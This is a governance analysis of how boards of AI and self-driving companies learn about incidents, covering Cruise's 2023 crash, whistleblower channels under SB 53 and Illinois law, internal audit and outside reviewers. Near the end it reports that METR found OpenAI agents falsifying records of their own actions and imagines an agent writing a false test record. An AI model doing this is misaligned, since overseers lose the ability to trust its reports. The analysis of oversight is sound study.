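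GM was well placed to hear about incidents at Cruise. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board, and GM executives held four of the seven seats. Cruise reported all major incidents to GM, including how it had handled them, according to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale* (Mathews, 2024). GM's head of product safety also met regularly with Cruise's leaders.

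The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for both companies. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, draws on 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents. It traces how news of the dragging spread through Cruise:

| Time | Who had the information |
| --- | --- |
| Night of 2 October | A contractor at the scene, who photographed a trail of blood |
| 3 October, 3:45 a.m. | Staff in a chat channel with 77 members, after an engineering director posted about it |
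| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people in a crisis meeting, including the chief operating officer |
| 6:45 a.m. | The senior leadership team, including chief executive Kyle Vogt |
| About noon | The chief legal officer, by his own recollection |
| 6 October | The public, through an article in Forbes |

The news took roughly nine hours to reach the chief executive, partly for technical reasons. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until it had processed the rest of the car's data, more than four hours later. The chief legal officer says he went into an 11:30 a.m. meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) still unaware of the dragging, which other executives had discussed almost five hours earlier.

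The executives who did know chose not to correct what Cruise had told the press. Engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix, but Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify it. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". Either decision could have gone to the board, since a mistake could lead to Cruise losing its licence.

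It is not known when the directors learned of the dragging. The report's hour-by-hour account follows Cruise's staff and executives. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's and almost nothing about contact between the two companies. GM was one of Quinn Emanuel's clients, but the law firm's task was to examine what Cruise had told regulators, which may explain the gap.

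On 24 October Barra promoted Cruise's expansion plans on a call with financial analysts, and the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit the same day. Barra may have known about the dragging by then, since Forbes had reported it 18 days earlier. On 16 October DMV officials had accused Cruise of misleading them, but Cruise's own government affairs team did not hear that a suspension was likely until 23 October, the day before the call. A director could have known about the accident without knowing that the regulator had stopped trusting the company.

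GM's involvement did improve Cruise's reporting to the federal road safety regulator. Cruise had left the dragging out of its first two written reports, and a paralegal had filed the second without review by a lawyer. GM urged Cruise to include the dragging in the third, filed on 3 November. A parent company adds layers of management, but it can also bring in people who know what regulators expect and were not involved in the original mistake.

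Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, but in November 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. In March 2025 a federal judge found it plausible that Cruise and its cofounder had intentionally misdirected investors "to cover up the truth", according to Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025). The ruling allowed part of the investors' case to proceed but did not decide what anyone intended.

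After the crash, GM put another of its own directors on Cruise's board and gave a GM software executive an observer's seat. Mathews reports that Cruise's new chief safety officer could veto any expansion. Quinn Emanuel also recommended a small regulatory team that would report to Cruise's chief executive and be overseen by the board. None of the law firm's published recommendations sets a deadline for telling directors about a serious accident.

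### What independent ratings measure

Two organisations regularly grade AI companies on safety, including their governance. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, checks whether a company has a system for reporting risks to senior management and the board, and whether a board committee oversees decisions about risk. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers legal structure and whistleblowing policies under governance. The index's 2025 editions graded Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but not Microsoft.

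These ratings make companies easier to compare and give them a reason to publish their rules. But the graders work mostly from public documents, although the index's graders also survey the companies. They can check whether a company promises to report to its board, but not whether a particular report arrived, how late it was or what managers left out. They may also miss rules that the parent company keeps in a separate document, such as Alphabet's committee charter.

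Graders would probably have scored Cruise quite well on board reporting in September 2023. It had a written playbook for its most serious incidents, a practice of reporting them to GM, and a board full of GM executives. But one employee told Quinn Emanuel that staff had abandoned the playbook on the night of the crash because it took too much manual work. Graders could assess actual practice more accurately by asking each company for the dates when staff first noticed each incident it has disclosed and when someone first told an outside director.

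## Channels to the board that do not run through management

A director who doubts what executives say needs to hear from someone who can reach the board without the executives' permission. Staff, internal auditors and outside reviewers can do this in principle, but at AI companies much of what they report still goes to a manager first.

### Staff reports

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former staff could raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They wanted proof of anonymity because an employee who uses a company hotline is complaining about the company that runs it.

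In reply, OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The company did not say in its statement that hotline calls would reach the committee, which then included Altman.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) loosely connects employees' safety concerns to the board. Employees should normally raise these concerns with colleagues as part of their work. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, they can go to the Compliance team directly or through the hotline it manages. Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts. They may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it, or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "as appropriate".

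Management therefore still decides whether the SSC hears about a concern. Some filtering is reasonable, since part-time directors can't hear every argument about whether a model is ready. But Compliance could send the committee a one-line entry for each concern it closes, though the policy doesn't require it.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct more formally than safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days, and it may notify the board's audit committee if the allegations are serious. Its policy lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but treats an intentional breach of a safety policy as misconduct. An employee who finds that a colleague skipped a required test often won't know whether it was intentional. If Compliance treats the report as a safety concern, there is no formal investigation.

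Anthropic has a separate channel for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, says staff can report anonymously through an outside platform, NAVEX, and that some research partners seem to be able to use it too. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer by default, but staff who distrust the officer can go to the board instead. While Sam McCandlish was the officer, the board's contact for these reports was Daniela Amodei, the company's president, so employees who bypassed him still reported to an executive. If that is still the arrangement, Anthropic could easily fix it by making an outside director the contact.

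The channel is also limited to breaches of the scaling policy. Anthropic says it handles other misconduct under other policies, but it had not published them when AIWI wrote. An employee who saw an incident that did not breach the scaling policy might therefore not know where to report it.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The company must update the employee every month on what it is doing about the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, but it doesn't have to share them with an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

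This is a clear improvement on "as appropriate", because Compliance can't decide that a qualifying report should never reach the directors. But the rule has several weaknesses:

- The exception means that the company need not show a report to the person it accuses, but doesn't expressly forbid the company to do so.
- Officers receive the reports as well as directors. If only four people knew about a skipped test, their boss could probably guess who wrote the report.
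- "Once each quarter" permits long gaps. A company could share reports on 2 January and not again until 30 June.
- The reports go to the directors of the developer. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, and the SSC members Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano are not directors of OpenAI's business, though Kolter should still get the reports under OpenAI's agreement with California.

The act's civil penalties also don't appear to cover a failure to share staff reports with the board.

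SB 53's new protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a false test record would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, SB 53 covers only people whose employment contracts are under Californian law. The California Legislature also removed contractors from the bill's protections, although a contractor may be the first to see a problem, as happened after the Cruise crash. OpenAI's own policy covers contractors.

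Employees who do qualify have fairly strong protection against retaliation. Once they show that their report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the act protects only reports to certain recipients, including the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people with authority over the employee. It doesn't mention directors. A member of the SSC who isn't on the business's board may not count as having authority over an OpenAI engineer, so an engineer who wrote to Christiano could have weaker legal protection than one who called the attorney general.

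Staff may still decide not to take the risk. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Keeping a complaint inside the company therefore doesn't guarantee safety, though the figure doesn't show that internal reporting is more dangerous than external reporting, because most people probably report internally first. Even the executives who approached OpenAI's directors in 2023 feared exposure, and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say their colleagues are now afraid to speak.

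Illinois's AI safety law copies California's quarterly rule almost word for word. New York's equivalent law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Internal audit

An internal audit team works for the company but reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. It tests whether the company's procedures work and whether staff follow them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) compares the team's head with a chief risk officer, who tells the board how large the risks are. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the risk officer's reports.

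In 2022, an auditor could have checked what Altman told OpenAI's directors about the GPT-4 approvals against the Deployment Safety Board's records. But Schuett finds it hard to tell what internal audit would have changed in the board crisis of 2023.

Schuett argues that internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate view of risk and act as a contact for whistleblowers. The people who test a model are often the people who built it, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. Similarly, a developer may have promised in its safety framework to pause if its safeguards are inadequate, but a pause is so expensive that staff will be tempted to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could attend the discussions where staff make these judgments, interview the people involved and read the documents. Whistleblowers might trust an auditor more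 than a manager, and reporting to an internal auditor would keep sensitive technical details inside the company.

Schuett accepts that auditors would annoy people and slow some launches. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and an audit that found serious flaws in that work might have added weeks or months. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, show that the burden depends heavily on what the auditors examine. Checking a model for dangerous abilities takes scarce specialists and can delay a release, but auditors can find out who approved a launch, and on what information, mostly through interviews and paperwork.

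A board might start with an audit that reviews only documents because it is cheaper, but such an audit is also the most likely to mislead. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. Equifax had documented risk registers and procedures for handling incidents but had not patched known vulnerabilities, so an auditor who read only the documents could have given it a good report. Schuett also worries that a company may care more about being seen to have auditors than about what they find.

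**Expertise and independence.** Few people know both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett suggests that a company could hire people from each field and train them. Gomez and colleagues think the best balance is for the company to appoint its own head of audit and bring in outside specialists. Auditors who come from the safety teams know where to look, but they shouldn't review procedures they recently helped design. Executives can influence auditors informally. The board can limit this by approving the audit plan itself, so that management can't quietly drop an awkward subject.

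The timing of audits is harder to fix. Most industries audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a developer releasing at that rate would launch about three models between annual audits. Auditors can do a quicker review after an incident, but it still takes six to eight weeks and gives less assurance.

It is unclear whether any leading AI developer has an internal audit team for safety. When Schuett last revised the paper, in 2024, none of them seemed to have an internal audit function, though Anthropic had a team whose job was to show how its alignment methods could fail. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks. A company could since have set up an internal audit team for safety without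 announcing it. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have internal auditors because they are large listed companies, but internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including suspicious behaviour by employees. The plan applies to models that could automate much of AI research. Such a system could catch a false test record within hours. It could do part of the job of internal audit, but only if the alerts went to the directors as well as to the managers responsible for the work.

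### Outside reviewers

METR has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic. It gets access by agreement with the company, so management has a lot of influence over what it can examine. When METR looked into the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope of its review, and it is not clear whether METR briefed OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee directly.

METR's main protection is that it can publish. A director can read its report without asking an executive for a copy, and would notice if management's summary left out the worst part. But the report can't cover anything METR didn't see. When METR reviewed Anthropic's analysis of whether its models might sabotage the company's work, the assurance rested mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions, according to Gomez and colleagues. METR did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence.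 There were good security reasons for this, but it means a director who reads the report is still relying indirectly on management's word.

Anthropic aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its Risk Reports. Its directors would learn more from these reviews if they, rather than management, chose the reviewers and saw the findings before management could comment. Alphabet's risk committee already has the right to hire its own advisers. Any board could do something similar by having a committee chair sign the reviewers' contract and set the scope of their work.

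From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California considered a similar rule for SB 53 but dropped it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee there had wanted to wait until 2030 to give the AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has given the industry two years less, and a shortage of qualified auditors in 2028 seems likely.

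Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), an auditor will check whether the developer has published a safety framework and followed it. The developer must let the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

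The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. It can face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to have an audit, and $3 million for a repeat failure.

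These are much stronger terms than a voluntary reviewer usually gets. But although the act requires the developer to hire the auditor, it doesn't specify who at the company should do so, or require anyone to send the report to the board. In financial audits of American listed companies, the board's audit committee must hire and oversee the auditor, who reports to it directly. An AI company's board could adopt the same arrangement for its safety audit without a change in the law.

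### A skipped test recorded as done

Suppose a company's framework requires 40 safety tests before a launch, including one that checks whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The team is behind schedule, and a manager copies the previous model's result for the biological weapon test into the record and marks the test as done. The directors receive a report that all 40 tests are complete.

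A colleague who knows that the test was skipped could report it that day. That violates the company's framework and therefore SB 53, so the colleague wouldn't need to show that the model was dangerous. The company would have to share the report with the directors by 31 March or, if it had already shared that quarter's reports in February, by 30 June. The directors would see the allegation and the company's response, which might be that the team had since run the test and found nothing.

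But if only the manager knew, nobody else could report it. The same is true if an AI agent ran the tests and wrote the record itself. This worry is realistic because METR found agents at OpenAI that had falsified parts of the record of their own actions.

An internal auditor could find the problem without a tip by asking for the test's raw output, because the team would have none, or only files from the older model. An auditor who read only the signed record would find nothing wrong, and even a careful one who sampled 10 of the 40 tests would have only a 25% chance of picking the right one. With annual audits, the discovery would come about six months after the launch on average. The board would then see a written finding that the record was false and, in a good audit, an explanation of why nobody had noticed. Auditors could also check before each launch that raw output exists for all 40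 tests. This fairly mechanical check would catch the problem while the directors could still stop the release.

An outside evaluator such as METR might discover before the launch that the model was dangerous, if the company had asked it to test for biological risks, but it probably wouldn't learn that the company's own record was false. The Illinois auditor should be able to see both the record and the missing output, but the law sets no date for finishing the audit. If the audit ended in early 2029, the finding would come about a year after the launch.

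| Channel | What it depends on | When the board would probably hear | What the board would see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff report under SB 53 | A colleague who knows and is willing to report | Within four months | The allegation and the company's response |
| Annual internal audit | An auditor who asks for raw output and samples the right test | About six months after launch, on average | A finding that the record was false |
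| Internal check before each launch | An auditor who checks every test | Before the launch | A notice that one test has no output |
| Illinois audit | An auditor who looks beyond the record | Up to a year or more after launch | The full report if the board asks for it, or the redacted public copy |

A staff report would be much more useful if it went to the internal auditors. The employee could tell them which of the 40 tests to check, and they could look for the output that afternoon. The directors could then act on the company's own records without revealing who made the report. OpenAI's directors lacked that option in 2023, when they couldn't explain their decision without exposing Murati. This arrangement would work only if the auditors could write to the directors themselves. If their findings first went to the compliance chief who also runs the hotline, one person could still block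 both the hotline reports and the audit findings.
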